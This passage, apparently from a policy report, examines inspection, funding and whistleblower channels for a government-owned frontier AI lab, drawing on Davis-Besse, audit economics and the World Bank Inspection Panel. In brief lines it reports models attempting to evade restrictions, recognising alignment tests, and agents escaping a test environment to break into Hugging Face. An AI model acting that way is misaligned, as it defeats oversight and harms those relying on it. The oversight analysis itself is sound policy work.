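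A FirstEnergy official said that during the refuelling shutdown of 2000, one of the two resident inspectors saw a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. That inspector told GAO that he did not remember the photographs and would not have thought them significant at the time. The other said he read all such reports but did not recall this one, and that he would have trusted the company to clean the lid before restarting. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, however, states that the senior resident did learn of the deposits at the start of that shutdown but did not tell his supervisor or follow them up. FirstEnergy's work orders wrongly recorded that staff had cleaned the lid, so an inspector who checked only the paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

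The resident inspectors knew about all the signs, and some officials in the regional office knew about a few, but nobody told a corrosion specialist, who might have understood them. A regional inspector who oversaw the company's examination of the lid in 2000 had not heard of the NRC's own bulletins on boric acid. Only a minority of people at the NRC knew of tests showing that acid from a leaking tube could eat four inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for the plant's instruments to measure.

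The NRC's procedures made the signs easier to ignore. Inspectors accepted a leakage rate that had at least doubled because it was still within the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute for untraced leakage. From 2000, inspection reports could discuss only issues of more than minor significance, and inspectors stopped including the leak in them. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. Its regional office was busy with plants it considered worse, and for much of two refuelling periods it had no senior project engineer assigned to Davis-Besse.

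The NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It said that the regulator, the company and the industry had failed to learn from earlier leaks, that the company had neglected safety problems, and that the regulator had failed to put together what it already knew. Senior managers endorsed all but two of its 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. GAO thought the response too narrow and wanted the NRC to watch for early changes in how a company approaches safety. The NRC refused, saying this would mean managing the plant. It also said that it has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information.

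Governments that own a lab are entitled to ask how its managers run it, so they don't need to draw the line where the NRC did. They could have their inspectors report trends as well as breaches. If a model's rate of attempts to get around its restrictions doubled in a month, that would be worth a specialist's time even if the new rate were still within the lab's limit. Resident inspectors should also be able to send an oddity straight to a specialist without first showing that it matters, since those at Davis-Besse could not have shown that.

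Trouble at another plant finally exposed the hole. Inspections at Oconee, in South Carolina, found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube in early 2001, and the NRC asked similar plants to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling. The NRC drafted an order to shut FirstEnergy's plant down, then settled for a shutdown in mid-February 2002. It later estimated that the lid would have failed after another 2 to 13 months of operation. A jointly owned lab has no sister plants, so its inspectors would depend on other AI companies being willing to share their own problems.

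A modification would have let people examine the lid properly, but FirstEnergy had also put it off for more than a decade, mainly because of cost. In the meantime, they looked through five-by-seven-inch openings. Logging and access for inspectors are likewise cheap to design into a new data centre and easy to postpone once it is built.

Davis-Besse can't show that residents are a bad idea. Nobody writes a long report when a resident points out a leak and the company fixes it, so the successes are hard to count. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with others made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites better industry performance, new technology and direction from Congress and the president. The NRC still expects to keep at least two residents at every operating reactor, according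 to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Cutting hours may be reasonable after 25 years of records from dozens of reactors. A new lab would have no such record, and even a good record doesn't rule out a serious problem, since Davis-Besse had one.

### What governments and auditors do now

Direct checks on AI companies are currently more like visits than a permanent presence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before their release. Outsiders would notice a release anyway, and by the time the testers arrive, the lab has finished training the model and may have been using it internally for weeks. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so inspectors learn less from good behaviour. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test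 in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Inspectors who can read logs of the model's ordinary work depend less on tests.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor who visits one day a year would have about a one-in-twelve chance of being there during a given 30-day test run, so annual audits have to rely mainly on records. Those records can reveal a shortened test months later, if somebody saved the schedule. Such laws might well not cover a lab that governments set up by treaty, in which case the members would have to write an equivalent duty into the founding agreement.

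### Why each member may leave inspection to the others

Ten governments may fail to pay for an inspection of the lab even if they agree on what inspectors should see, want the same thing from the lab, and would gain far more from the inspection than it costs. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, explains why with a mathematical model of two congressional committees that oversee one agency.

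The agency carries out a project that both committees value. They can see what it costs, but not how much of the cost was avoidable. The cost is D = θ − ξ, where θ is the part the agency can't avoid and ξ is the effort it puts into saving money. Only the agency knows θ and ξ separately. Either committee can pay for an audit, which has some chance of revealing θ. The committees then offer the agency rewards, and the agency decides how hard to work. Both committees learn whatever either one's audit reveals, as they would if the findings were made public.

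When the two committees don't know θ, each holds back on rewards without considering how this hurts the other, so the agency works less hard than it would for a single principal who also didn't know θ. If an audit succeeds, the agency works as hard as it would for one fully informed principal. Several owners therefore have a reason to want an audit that a single owner lacks.

They also have a reason not to pay for it. Let C be the cost of an audit that always reveals the truth, X the value of its findings to each committee, and Z the extra benefit to the committee that pays, such as favourable publicity. A committee pays alone only if X + Z exceeds C, but the two committees together gain if 2X + Z exceeds C. When C lies between those two amounts, neither pays, although both could be better off sharing the cost.

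Gailmard's results are for two principals. Extending the same reasoning to ten gives an audit a value to the group of 10X + Z, where X is the shared benefit to each member and Z is the private benefit to the member that pays. Suppose an audit costs 6, X is 2 and Z is 1. A member that pays gets 2 + 1 = 3, less than the cost, so no member pays. But the audit would be worth 10 × 2 + 1 = 21 to the group, a gain of 15 after its cost.

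If only two governments owned the lab, the same audit would be worth 5 to them together, and they would be right not to buy it. With three owners, it would be worth 7. Each new member makes the audit more valuable to the group but doesn't give anyone a stronger reason to pay for it.

This result does not depend on conflicting aims, and it applies to any oversight that takes the members' time or money, including investigating complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz could assume that alarms require almost no time or money because interest groups gather the information. Gailmard suggests that the two accounts can be reconciled if interest groups lack access to the facts an audit would reveal. Interest groups usually wouldn't have that access at a frontier lab.

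The model doesn't account for the fact that governments on a council may want different things, or that one that pays for an audit may keep the results to itself. Gailmard assumes that findings spread completely and mentions partial leakage as a case for later work. If a government can keep its findings private, the others can free-ride less, but they also learn less.

### When better audits make things worse

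In Gailmard's model, more reliable inspectors widen the range of costs at which the principals buy too few audits. A more reliable audit is worth more to both committees, but the one that pays for it counts only its own gain.

The principals can even end up worse off. Suppose, using invented figures, that two governments would each gain 10 from learning the truth, and that an audit costs 3 and gives the government paying for it a private benefit of 1. If an audit works 70% of the time, both governments buy one, because a second audit raises the chance of learning the truth from 70% to 91%. That increase is worth 2.1 to the government paying for the second audit, and the private benefit brings its total gain to 3.1, just above the cost.

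Now suppose that audits improve and work 75% of the time. A second audit would raise the chance of learning the truth from 75% to about 94%. That is worth 1.9 to the government considering it, or 2.9 with the private benefit, which is less than the audit costs, so it leaves the audit to the other government. The chance that they learn the truth falls from 91% before the improvement to 75%, and their joint gain after costs falls from 14.2 to 13. Once audits work more than about 81% of the time, a single audit leaves the two better off than they were at the start. Still, a council can't assume that better tools will produce more oversight if members decide separately whether to pay.

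Setting up a special oversight committee may not help much either. In the model, the more the principals care about oversight relative to their own private benefits, the wider the range of costs at which they provide too little of it. Gailmard finds suggestive support in Joel Aberbach's research on Congress, which found that committees devoted to oversight had less developed information networks than committees that also made policy.

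### Paying for the inspectors

The most direct remedy is for the founding agreement to require contributions rather than leave the decision to each member. If each of the ten contributes 0.6, together they cover the cost of 6, and each receives a shared benefit of 2. Members' contributions also fund international nuclear safeguards inspections. Gailmard suggests that Congress may have done something similar in 1946, when it reorganised itself and greatly expanded its committees' staff, which made oversight easier for all its members.

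Governments do sometimes stop paying. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) describes how the United States withheld its contribution to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member in 2011. The United States formally left in 2019. In the 1990s, members of the World Health Organization froze its regular budget and major donors cut their funding after a report found that the organization was not fulfilling its mandate. An inspectorate would be most likely to lose funding just after it had found something an important member did not want to hear.

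The NRC's budget suggests a partial defence against governments underfunding the inspectors. Of the $626 million it had for fiscal year 2004, about $546 million came from fees on the businesses it regulates, according to GAO. At a jointly owned lab, each member could pay a single contribution, with the inspectorate's share deducted before the lab receives anything. A government that wanted to cut the inspectors' funding would then have to cut the lab's as well, and lose some of its claim on the models. The agreement should also set a minimum number of inspectors. Otherwise the council will be tempted to reduce their number after every year without an incident.

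Once the inspectors have a secure income, someone has to make sure that they inspect. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan 2015) models a principal who can't judge the work and hires a chain of overseers. Each overseer can take the trouble to investigate, and then decides whether to keep or fire the person below. If the overseers already know whether the work succeeded, none of them investigates. They keep people after a success and fire them after a failure, which the principal could have done alone. If the outcome is still unknown, a single overseer gives the principal only a limited ability to get more effort from the agent doing the work. Adding a second overseer, who judges the first, can leave the principal better off than having no overseers.

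The model fits only loosely because the lab's inspectors could not fire its staff. But most reckless training runs would probably end without visible harm, so inspectors would have little reason to look hard if the council renewed their contracts after every uneventful year. A small second team could repeat a sample of the inspections, and the council could judge inspectors by what they examined.

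The inspectorate might also drift away from what its members want. Heldt and colleagues compared sixteen UN institutions and found that staffing rules in the organisation's favour came close to being a necessary condition for acting against members' intentions. They inferred such behaviour partly from members' reactions, including budget cuts, which can have other causes. The finding still poses a problem for the lab, because inspectors need secure jobs to report things that governments dislike. Heldt and colleagues identified two patterns. In one, these staffing rules came with broad authority and a vague mandate, a combination that a precise list of what inspectors must examine would help avoid. In the other, the rules came with wide access for third parties, which the inspectorate would have if it took advice from outside experts.

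A rich member could pay for everything. If one of the ten expected to gain 8 from an audit that costs 6, it would buy the audit without waiting for the others, who would share the findings for free. This needs no negotiation and could start at once. But the payer would buy only as much inspection as suited it, even if a second audit were worth having for the group, and it could stop paying after an election. The other nine would also have to trust that it was passing on everything its inspectors found, including anything that embarrassed its own companies. Paying for the inspectors would also give that country considerable influence over the lab, regardless of the voting rules.

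Alternatively, each government could keep its own experts to watch the lab. Political scientists call such staffs shadow bureaucracies because they duplicate work that an international body already does. Duplication can be useful. If two teams each spot a problem 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will spot it 84% of the time. At Davis-Besse, the second resident added very little because both residents trusted the company to clean the lid. Experts from different countries, with different training, might do better.

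Ten separate national staffs would cost 60 in the example where one inspection costs 6, and most small members would not pay for one. The governments that could afford a staff would come to council meetings knowing what the tests had found, while the rest would have to rely on what those governments or the director told them. National teams would also raise fears of spying, because each would report to a government that might want the lab's methods for its own companies or armed forces. A lab that suspected this would show all the visitors less. Resident inspectors at American reactors can walk around without an escort partly because they work for a single regulator. Ten national teams seem unlikely to get the same freedom near the weights of a frontier model.

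A joint inspectorate with a protected share of the lab's budget looks the most likely of these arrangements to last. Members would still fear spying, since inspectors have home countries too, but the council could vet one staff more easily than ten separate ones. The inspectorate would send its full reports to every member at the same time, and governments with the money could still keep a few experts of their own to read them. A government that doubted the reports could have the right to choose one inspection a year, which the joint inspectors would carry out and report to all ten members.

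## Making it safe for staff to report

Outsiders would rarely notice a new training run, shortened safety tests, weakened security or internal deployment, so an early complaint about any of these would almost certainly have to come from an employee. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, Ganz and Koch (2026) expect employees to be much better than regulators at detecting risks, because few people outside the companies understand the technology or the culture around it.

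Employees can see a sign of trouble without anyone understanding what it means, as happened at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over the break-in alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. A reporting channel therefore has to accept puzzling observations as well as accusations.

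### Where the 40% figure comes from

Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective." As evidence, they say whistleblowers in other industries bring 40% of fraud to light and internal audits 16.5%, citing a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal. The numbers appear to come from the 2016 *Report to the Nations* by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which asked its members about 2,410 frauds they had investigated. Tips led to the detection of 39.1% of those frauds, and internal audits to 16.5%.

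Employees supplied only about half of the tips in that survey, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous callers. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 20% of the frauds, or perhaps 25% if all the anonymous callers were also employees. That is still more than internal audits found, but the gap is much smaller than the guide suggests. The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody detected.

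Fraud may be a poor guide to AI risk. The survey covered people who cheat their employer, so the employer usually wants to hear about it, but in a lab the director may have made the risky decision. Fraud is also illegal, while an engineer who thinks a training run is reckless is making a prediction that honest colleagues may dispute. And because fraud often goes on for months, a late tip can still stop it, whereas a report that arrives after a training run may be too late. The survey gives good reason to have a channel for tips, but no basis for estimating how many dangerous decisions it would catch.

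### What keeps staff quiet

Frontier AI companies pay their staff largely in shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Employees who leave or lose their jobs before their shares vest (become their property) can lose several years' worth of equity.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer has $1 million in unvested shares and sees a 20% chance of being fired for reporting a danger. The expected loss is $200,000. If the law requires full compensation but the engineer has only a 50% chance of proving retaliation, the expected loss falls to $100,000. If the law instead makes the employer prove that it had another reason, and this raises the engineer's chance of winning to 80%, the expected loss falls to $40,000. But if courts can award only lost salary,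 the expected loss in shares remains $200,000. Ganz and Koch think US courts would probably include lost equity in compensation, but they want the law to say so explicitly.

Many employees also depend on their employer for a visa. A foreign researcher who loses their job may have to leave the country, and pursuing a lawsuit from abroad is hard. Ganz and Koch propose temporary permission to stay when there is reasonable cause to believe the reported conduct occurred.

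According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when a court might refuse to enforce them, because an employee can't be sure in advance what the court will do. Trade secret law adds to the uncertainty. Since 2016 a US statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. LawAI gives the example of a tester who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but whose company releases it anyway. If the release breaks no law, neither that immunity nor California's general whistleblower statute protects the tester.

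Some employees keep quiet out of loyalty. People who joined a lab because they thought it was the most careful may fear that a complaint will help a less careful competitor or hurt colleagues they respect. Others expect a report to achieve nothing, which Ganz and Koch consider the main deterrent. Better legal protection won't persuade them unless they see somebody act on reports.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

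In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing their vested equity. The agreements covered even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

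That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported their argument that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments did not. They asked for protection against retaliation and a culture of open criticism. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline. Both the hotline and the company's promise to drop the worst contract terms came well before the disputes of 2026.

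### The departures of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues say the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In February researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic gave public warnings as they left, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*.

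Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. He left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026). Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which reported that the company had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, added that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

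So at least some employees can criticise a lab's general direction in public and keep their jobs, but that doesn't mean they could safely report a particular decision. Resignations also make poor alarms. Coxon's warning reached more than 100 million people overnight, but a council that read it would not have known which training run or test record to examine.

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

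Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They wrote that Korbak had followed the company's existing policies while OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Board members and senior executives knew about this work, and Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

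OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR. It has not published the details.

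On 12 October Fortune published *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. They point out that Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for outside evaluators less than three weeks before the dismissals, and they accuse OpenAI of policing its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so he isn't a neutral judge. The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Even if it did, they could deter other employees, who can't tell which conduct got the three dismissed. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, and a new lab should do that before it invites any evaluators in.

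### What three sets of rules protect

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025 for suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment by late August 2026.

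| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Office channel | US federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone with a work-related link, including contractors and former staff | Employees, and contractors too in the defence-bill version |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
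| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with power over the matter | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish | The federal government, or someone inside the company |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through certain listed kinds of event, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. LawAI objected to an earlier draft because a model that gave excellent advice on conventional explosives would fall outside such a list. The final law kept a list, and Ganz and Koch recommend having none. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments also narrowed the group of people who qualify for whistleblower protection.

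An engineer on the training team might learn that managers have cut the safety tests from three weeks to one. SB 53's special protection probably doesn't apply, because assessing risk isn't the engineer's job. California's older statute covers any employee who reports a breach of law. That would help if the company had published a promise to test for three weeks, because SB 53 requires large developers to keep such promises. In the EU, the engineer could argue that the company had failed in its duty to assess serious risks from its most capable models. Under the federal proposal, the engineer would have to reasonably believe in a "substantial and specific" danger, which may be difficult because the missing tests would have shown whether there was one.

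Ganz and Koch's checklist would cover this engineer as well as contractors, outside evaluators and people the company suspects of reporting. Employees would need only a reasonable belief in what they report, whatever their motives. The guide also protects "duty speech", or reports that are part of someone's normal work. Otherwise a company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was just doing their job and so didn't count as a whistleblower.

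Under the guide's proposal, the law would presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report. More generally, the employee would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. If the executive's objections in the January dispute at OpenAI counted as protected reports, the company would have had to produce its evidence, though this would not have decided who was right.

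The guide doesn't fully solve the problem that the October dismissals exposed. Its channels lead to managers, boards, law enforcement, regulators and legislators, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. The guide protects people who assist lawful investigations, but a company could argue that an inquiry it commissioned itself doesn't count, or that an employee told the evaluator more than the inquiry required. A lab that relies on outside evaluators should therefore protect what its staff tell them, within written limits.

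Ganz and Koch don't recommend that the United States protect disclosures to the public, because it has no precedent for doing so. EU law protects them in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. A public warning can force action when every official channel is blocked, but it can also reveal a dangerous capability or a valuable method. LawAI warns that an overly broad law would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. Staff will need to go public less often if the official channel is more trustworthy.

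### What a treaty changes

All these laws assume that an employee can take the employer to court. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so a researcher dismissed by a treaty lab might be unable to use the host country's employment law. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), two men who worked at the European Space Agency through an outside firm had tried to sue the agency in a German labour court. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the agency's immunity, largely because the men had other reasonable ways to pursue their claims.

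Without immunity, the host country could use its courts to pressure a lab that belongs to ten governments. But the founding agreement has to replace the legal protection that staff lose because of immunity. CERN, for example, accepts the jurisdiction of the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears staff disputes from dozens of organisations. Staff normally have to exhaust internal appeals first, which can take a long time. A treaty lab would need a tribunal that can suspend a dismissal within days, and should open it to contractors and evaluators.

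The immunity clause may matter less to staff on loan from a member government, because the lab doesn't control their careers. Suppose a ministry that wants the next model quickly lends the lab an engineer for three years. If the engineer reports a skipped test, the ministry could end the loan early or withhold a promotion, even if the lab does nothing wrong. The case of Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on loan to the UN, shows how dependent such staff can be. He applied for asylum in the United States in 1983, and the UN let his contract run out although his supervisor wanted to keep him. The UN's own tribunal upheld the decision. Although Yakimetz wasn't a whistleblower, an engineer who displeased a home government could end up in the same position.

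A government-funded lab might not pay in shares, which would remove one of the main pressures on private-sector staff to stay silent. However, international officials often receive tax-free salaries and generous pensions, and their right to live in the host country usually depends on the job. The host country could promise, in its agreement with the lab, to let a dismissed complainant stay until the tribunal has ruled.

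Secrecy rules may be stricter at a multinational lab than at a company. A researcher who gives a company's secrets to the wrong person risks a lawsuit or sometimes prosecution, but one who gives a member state's classified information to another member could face an espionage charge at home. The researcher might also not know which of the ten governments to tell. Their own government may favour the project, while one that opposes it may use the report for its own ends. The director can then accuse the researcher of serving whichever government received the report.

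### Anders Kompass and the United Nations

A case at the United Nations shows several of these features. In July 2014 Anders Kompass, a Swedish director at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave French diplomats an internal report in which children in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French soldiers. The soldiers were not under UN command, and France had the power to prosecute them. French authorities opened an investigation.

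In April 2015 the UN suspended Kompass, saying he had broken confidentiality by handing over a report that identified the victims. The UN's whistleblower rules at the time protected disclosures to outsiders only in narrow circumstances. As a UN official, he had to appeal to the UN Dispute Tribunal rather than a Swiss court. Within three weeks, the tribunal ordered the UN to lift the suspension. In December an independent panel led by Marie Deschamps, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court, found that he had not abused his authority and called the UN's handling of the children's allegations a gross institutional failure. An internal investigation cleared him in January 2016. He resigned that year, citing the lack of accountability at the UN.

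Kompass's choice of which government to tell was defensible because only one could prosecute the soldiers. At a lab with ten owners, the choice would rarely be so clear. The UN's objection had some merit, since the children were entitled to protection. A secure channel between the UN and prosecutors, with agreed rules for handling names, might have avoided the conflict. Kompass was not on loan from Sweden, but he had support there, and Sweden later made him an ambassador. An official whose government disliked the disclosure might have had no job to go to at home.

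The UN's internal courts do not always protect staff who report wrongdoing. James Wasserstrom reported suspected corruption at the UN mission in Kosovo in 2007, and the UN's ethics office declined to protect him. He won his case in the UN Dispute Tribunal in 2012, but the UN's appeals tribunal overturned the result in 2014, holding that staff could not challenge the ethics office's findings in court. A lab's founding agreement should explicitly give staff the right to challenge such findings in court.

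### A channel for the lab

The channel probably belongs in a small reporting office inside the inspectorate. Its staff would have the security clearance and technical knowledge to understand a report, and they wouldn't answer to the lab's director. Anyone who works at the lab, including contractors, evaluators and staff on loan, could report a danger that they reasonably believe exists, whether or not it breaks a rule. The office would notify all ten governments at the same time without naming the complainant, so nobody would have to choose which government to tell. Reports about the inspectorate itself would go to an outside judge whom the council appoints for a fixed term.

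The founding agreement should treat a report to this office as lawful under every member's secrecy laws. It should also bar members from recalling or penalising staff on loan for reporting. If a home government does so anyway, the agreement should let the lab hire the person directly. A government could still punish its own official quietly, so staff on loan will probably never be as free to speak as permanent staff. This is a reason to have permanent staff on every safety team.

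Anonymity has limits too. If four people knew about a shortened test, the director can guess who reported it. If inspectors came only after reports, every visit would also reveal that someone had made one. Random inspections can provide some cover. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors make 20 random checks a year and five in response to reports. If both kinds look the same, the director can infer only a 20% chance that a particular check followed a report.

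A year without reports is a warning sign. Suppose staff notice 20 serious problems in a year and have a 30% chance of reporting each one. The chance of no reports at all is less than one in a thousand. If fear cuts the chance of reporting each problem to 2%, a year without reports becomes the most likely outcome, at about 67%. To tell whether staff are afraid to report or had little to report, inspectors should ask, whenever they find a problem themselves, whether any employee already knew about it. If employees knew about ten such problems and had reported only one, the reporting channel is failing.

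The office can look for other signs. Staff may report pay disputes but never concerns about a model, or people on loan from one country may never report anything. Complainants may leave the lab sooner than their colleagues. If the council learns of a danger from a resignation letter or a newspaper, the office should find out whether the person who disclosed it tried the official channel first and, if not, why.

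## Taking complaints from affected people, outside experts and rival governments

Employees will probably raise most of the early alarms about a jointly owned lab, but they can't see everything its models do once people outside the lab are using them. People harmed by a model, experts who have tested it against its competitors, and foreign intelligence services may all know things that nobody at the lab does. These groups need different things from a complaints channel and have different reasons to use one.

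### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank resembles the imagined lab in that governments own it and national courts have mostly been unable to hear cases against it. Until the 1990s, people who lost their homes to a dam the Bank had financed had no formal way to hold it to account.

In 1985 the World Bank lent $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river, although the project did not meet the conditions of India's environmental clearance, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Controversial Sardar Sarovar Project dam set to displace thousands* (2017). Indian activists led an international campaign against the dam. *Muddy waters* (Wade, 2011) describes nearly a decade of struggle, partly between the Bank's India division and its resettlement staff.

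The Bank eventually commissioned its first independent review of one of its projects. Bradford Morse, who led the review, told reporters in June 1992 that the project had gone ahead without the data needed to assess its effects, and that nobody had properly consulted the people affected. His remarks appear in an internal World Bank memo, *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992). That September, opponents of the dam took out full-page advertisements in three leading newspapers.

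The Bank's part in the project ended in 1993, but India kept building. Executive directors, who represent member governments on the Bank's board, then proposed a permanent complaints body. The University of Kassel's *Origin and Tasks* lists the Netherlands, Germany, Malaysia, Chile and Switzerland as the countries behind the proposal. The board created the Inspection Panel in September 1993. In a history by the World Bank Inspection Panel (2018), the Dutch director at the time recalls that after Narmada "there was no way to avoid the Inspection Panel." The member governments acted once the people affected had allies who could embarrass them. A lack of information doesn't fully explain why they hadn't acted earlier, because some of the Bank's employees had been objecting for years.

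The World Bank Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025) let any two people who live in a project's country complain if they believe the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by failing to follow its own policies. A local representative, or in exceptional cases a foreign one, can complain for them. A single executive director can complain about a serious alleged violation, and the board can order an investigation at any time. Complainants must already have raised the problem with the Bank's management, and the Panel will keep their names confidential if they ask. They can complain as soon as management begins to consider a project, before the Bank has lent anything.

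The Panel decides whether to register a complaint and gets a formal response from management. It then checks whether the complaint is eligible and recommends to the board whether to investigate. If the board approves an investigation, the complainants and the borrowing government may first try mediation. If either side refuses, or the talks fail, the Panel investigates whether a serious breach of the Bank's policies caused the harm. The Panel can't issue orders, but management has to answer its findings with a plan of action, which goes to the board.

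In the Panel's early years, the board rejected several investigations that the Panel had recommended, after borrowing governments objected. The board changed the rules in 1999 so that it would approve recommended investigations without judging the merits of the complaints. A council that owned a lab would also be tempted to block investigations when governments objected, so its inspectors should be able to open an investigation without a vote.

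By its 25th anniversary the Panel had received 128 complaints and was conducting its 36th investigation, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. It had therefore investigated a little over a quarter. The total had reached 186 complaints, about projects in 56 countries, by the time of IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). The low rate of investigation doesn't show that most complaints fail. As Devex's *What you need to know about the World Bank's Inspection Panel* explains, the Panel may decide against an investigation because it is satisfied with what management proposes to do. But it has also declined cases that look serious. Nigerian authorities evicted about 9,000 people from a Lagos slum during a project that the Bank was financing, and the Panel did not formally investigate, according to Devex's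 *Is the World Bank's Inspection Panel working the way it should?*

The IPS article is by Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, two law professors who helped establish the Panel. They count a road project in Uganda among the successes. People living near the road had complained that construction workers were sexually abusing girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015 and later tightened its rules for projects that bring many workers into an area. The complaint got results, but too late for the girls whom the workers had already abused.

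Bradlow and Hunter's example of failure involves a sister body that handles complaints about the Bank's lending to private companies. It found that the International Finance Corporation, the Bank's private-sector arm, had broken its own rules over a coal-fired power plant in India. Bradlow and Hunter say this finding was ignored. Fishermen and farmers from the area sued the corporation in the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that such organisations don't have absolute immunity, but lower courts then dismissed the case on other grounds.

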